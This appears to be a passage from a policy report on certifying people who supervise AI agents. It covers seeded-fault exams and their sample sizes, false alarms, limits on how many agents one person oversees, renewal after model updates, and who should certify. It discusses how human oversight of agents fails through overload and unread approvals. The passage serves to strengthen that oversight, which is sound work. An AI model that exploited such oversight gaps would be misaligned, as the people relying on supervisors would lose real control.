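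Certiprof already sells a certificate for "AI Agent Managers", who manage, supervise and govern agents. Such a general title cannot show that its holder would notice a false bank account. *The first hands-on AI Developer Certification* (Garrett-Smith, 2026) describes an exam that is closer to real work. Candidates develop software under supervision with their AI tools switched on, and examiners grade how well they direct the tools. Because the tools stay on throughout, the exam would need a second part without AI to test what a candidate can do when the agent fails.

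### How many faults a candidate must catch

NASA has a similar problem with inspectors who look for cracks in critical metal parts of crewed spacecraft. According to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), a test must show with 95% confidence that an inspector and method together detect at least 90% of flaws of a given size. One approved test uses at least 29 flawed specimens.

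A supervisor who catches exactly 90% of faults has a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of catching 29 in a row, and a worse supervisor has a smaller chance. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that a supervisor catches at least 90% of faults. The test uses 29 faults because with 28 the chance would be 5.2%, just above the usual 5% limit.

An examiner who allows one miss needs a test with 46 faults. A candidate who detects 90% of faults has a 4.8% chance of missing at most one of them (0.9^46 + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9^45). To show 95% detection, a candidate must catch 59 of 59 faults, because someone who detects 95% has a 4.8% chance of doing that (0.95^59).

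| Result needed to pass | Detection rate it demonstrates | Chance of passing for someone who catches 95% | Chance of passing for someone who catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 29 | At least 90% | 23% | 75% |
| 45 of 46 | At least 90% | 32% | 92% |
| 59 of 59 | At least 95% | 5% | 55% |

The 46-fault exam takes longer but is much fairer to good candidates. A quarter of people who catch 99% of faults would fail the 29-fault exam.

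The calculation assumes that each fault is an independent trial with the same chance of detection, but some faults are harder to catch than others. In the coding experiment, people fixed 8% of the hidden defects in one task and 75% in another. A perfect score on a mixture of faults is still evidence of good average detection, but it can hide a weakness with one type of fault. Suppose the accountant never misses a wrong amount but notices only half of all duplicate invoices. If two of the 29 faults are duplicates, she has a one in four chance of a perfect score. An employer that cares especially about duplicates should test them separately.

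Retakes also make a pass weaker evidence of competence. Metrorail allows operators three attempts when they recertify. With three attempts, a candidate who catches 90% of faults has about a 13% chance of passing, compared with 4.7% for one attempt. The examiner should set the number of attempts in advance and use new faults each time.

Candidates may also be more alert in the exam than at work, where faults are rare and people stop looking for them. In the coding experiment, people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had done a correct task in between. These samples are very small, but they suggest that an exam with faults close together will overstate how well candidates catch faults at work. Spacing the faults out makes the exam longer. People who found the hidden defects took an average of 10.8 minutes per task, so even 29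 faulty and 29 clean tasks would take more than ten hours at that pace.

Many capable people would fail. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they got wrong. If nearly everyone in a company fails, the company should improve the display, add automatic checks or run the agent at a lower level of autonomy, rather than hide the problem by lowering the pass mark.

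### Why false alarms count

A candidate can catch all 29 faults by rejecting every payment. Koshti and colleagues warn of the same problem with inspectors who call everything a flaw. NASA's standard requires an estimate of false calls but sets no maximum, and the guidebook uses 1% in its examples.

Even a low rate of false alarms causes a lot of work when faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 2,000 payments a month are wrong, and the accountant catches 90% of them but also stops 5% of the good ones. She stops 9 bad payments and about 100 good ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, she would stop only about 20 good ones. Statistical Engineering's *False Positives* explains that the share of alarms that are real depends on how common defects are, as well as on the test.

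The arithmetic for clean payments is the same as for faults. A candidate who checks 59 clean payments and stops none has shown a false-alarm rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 clean payments. That is probably too many for one sitting, but the employer could collect the results during normal work by checking whether the payments she stopped were wrong.

### How many agents one person can supervise

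The certificate should also limit how many agents a person may supervise. Suppose the accountant approves payments for 20 agents, one for each shop. If each agent raises 0.5 queries an hour and each query takes her 4 minutes, she spends 20 × 0.5 × 4 = 40 minutes of every hour on them. If each agent raised 1.5 queries an hour, she would need 120 minutes an hour, and could supervise only six agents within the original 40 minutes.

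Waits become long even before queries fill the supervisor's hour. If queries arrive at random, the average wait is 4 minutes at 0.5 queries per agent per hour, 8 minutes at 0.6 and 28 minutes at 0.7. She also has to look for errors the agents do not ask about. Checking each agent for two minutes an hour would add 40 minutes, so 20 agents would be too many even at the lowest of these rates.

Many current agents would need help more often than this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. If each step took two minutes, such an agent would need attention at least three times an hour. If each intervention took four minutes, a supervisor with 40 minutes available per hour could look after at most three of these agents.

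A person can nominally supervise far more machines than they can keep track of. *GURU* (2026) describes American military field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots, but that person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. By contrast, US rules allow a person to control only one small civilian drone at a time without a waiver.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before a failure gets through. A supervisor can avoid a backlog by approving requests without reading them. If the accountant still clears every query after the rate rises to 1.5, she is spending at most two minutes on each, and her employer should ask what she has stopped checking.

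No single limit on the number of agents per supervisor will suit every job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that the number of people a manager can oversee depends on the goal and the field, and says it is crucial to find the equivalent number for AI agents. More autonomy can also leave less time to intervene, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), so a limit set at level 3 may be too high at level 4. The employer should therefore run part of the exam with as many agents as the supervisor will oversee, and have them raise queries at the rate expected at work.

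### Renewal after a model update

Feng and colleagues would void an agent's certificate when its model, tools or surroundings change, with a quicker renewal for minor updates. Treating supervisors the same way would be time-consuming. With four new models a year and a ten-hour exam, each supervisor would spend 40 hours a year taking exams.

A short exercise costs less but proves little about one person. If a supervisor catches five faults out of five, the employer can be 95% confident only that the supervisor detects at least 55% of faults. The exercise is still worth doing because it shows supervisors how the new model fails, and because the employer can pool the results. If 12 supervisors each catch all five of their faults, 60 in total, the employer can be 95% confident that their average detection rate is at least 95%. The employer would then know that the group had adapted, though one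 or two members might not have.

The seeded faults should resemble the new model's own mistakes, but nobody knows what those are on the first day. So the company could run the new model one level lower for a few weeks. The accountant's agents would go back to preparing lists while she made the payments, which would take some of her time, and their mistakes would be used in the exercise.

Updates can change the workload too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company that chose between models by accuracy alone could give its supervisors about a third more work to review without realising it.

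Supervisors should have to take the full exam when an agent gets wider permissions or moves to a higher level of autonomy, because both change the supervisor's job. Employers also need to know when the model itself changes. A company that uses a model through a supplier's online service should have a contract that requires advance notice of model changes. Otherwise, supervisors may keep relying on habits that suited the old version.

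### Who should certify supervisors

The employer knows its own agents and can test supervisors on them, but Metrorail's incomplete exams show the risk of letting an employer grade its own staff.

A state authority would be more independent, and other employers could recognise its licence. But it would struggle to write exams for thousands of tasks and keep them current as models change. It would also have to justify the cost, and the cost of certifying American train dispatchers is already in dispute.

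A professional body could be a good compromise where one exists. Accountancy bodies already examine their members, and they could add questions on payment fraud, automation bias and the limits of AI agents. They could also follow ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for organisations that certify people. The revised version addresses AI, according to ANAB's *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024*. However, a professional body cannot know how a particular company has set up its payment agents.

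It therefore seems best to split certification between a general qualification and an employer's certificate, as the EU does for train drivers. The accountant's professional qualification would cover bookkeeping and financial controls. Her employer's certificate would name the task, the level of autonomy, the number of agents and the models she has been tested on. Someone outside the department that needs her should mark the exam, and an outside auditor should re-mark a sample of the recordings. A firm with three employees has no independent examiner, so it could buy recorded sessions and marking from a professional body. For programmers, a practical exam like Garrett-Smith's could serve as the general qualification if it also tested them without AI.

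This need not wait for legislation, because a large customer could require its suppliers to show exam results. The EU's duties for high-risk AI do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) expects that until then, if anything determines whether human oversight is real, it will be contracts.

### Approving the organisation instead

Another view is that regulators should approve the organisation and its system, not individual supervisors. The proposed US drone rule, Part 108, takes this approach. The company would hold the permit or certificate. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says that neither the operations supervisor nor the flight coordinator, who oversees individual flights, would need a government pilot's certificate. Companies running higher-risk operations would need a training programme and a safety management system.

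The FAA's Part 108 rule is not yet final. It was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The agency reasons that these drones depend much more on technology than on a pilot's skill. Flight coordinators could give simple commands, such as a change of height or heading, but could not fly the drone with a joystick. If the manufacturer's approved instructions did not require a coordinator, nobody would have to watch the flight. German industry wants to move in a similar direction with driverless cars. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) proposes letting legal entities, not only natural persons, serve as technical supervisors.

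This view has strengths. A company can change limits, displays and staffing, which an individual supervisor usually cannot, and one approval can cover hundreds of employees. Training also cannot make up for a system that people are unable to follow or stop. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the EU's oversight rules for assuming that people can understand an agent's actions in real time and that it is technically feasible to halt or reverse them.

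Testing everyone on everything would also be wasteful. NASA publishes standard flaw sizes for common inspection methods so that not every inspector needs an individual demonstration. Similarly, if a supplier of AI agents had shown that most qualified accountants catch nearly all false bank accounts on its approval screen, employers using that screen could give a shorter exam.

An approved organisation can still put an incompetent person in charge. Metrorail's rules looked sound until the safety commission examined individual records. Under Part 108, individual flight coordinators would also need five hours of recent experience.

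How much to rely on each approach should depend on the agent's level of autonomy. At level 5, the observer can do so little that regulators should concentrate on the agent, its limits and the company's plan for a shutdown. At levels 3 and 4, one person's judgement may be the last safeguard against an error that loses a customer's money, so that person should be tested directly.

A regulator could do both without examining every supervisor. It could approve a company's scheme for certifying supervisors, then visit unannounced and test a few randomly chosen supervisors with seeded faults. If those with current certificates missed most of the faults, the regulator would know the exam was not working, even if the company's records were complete.
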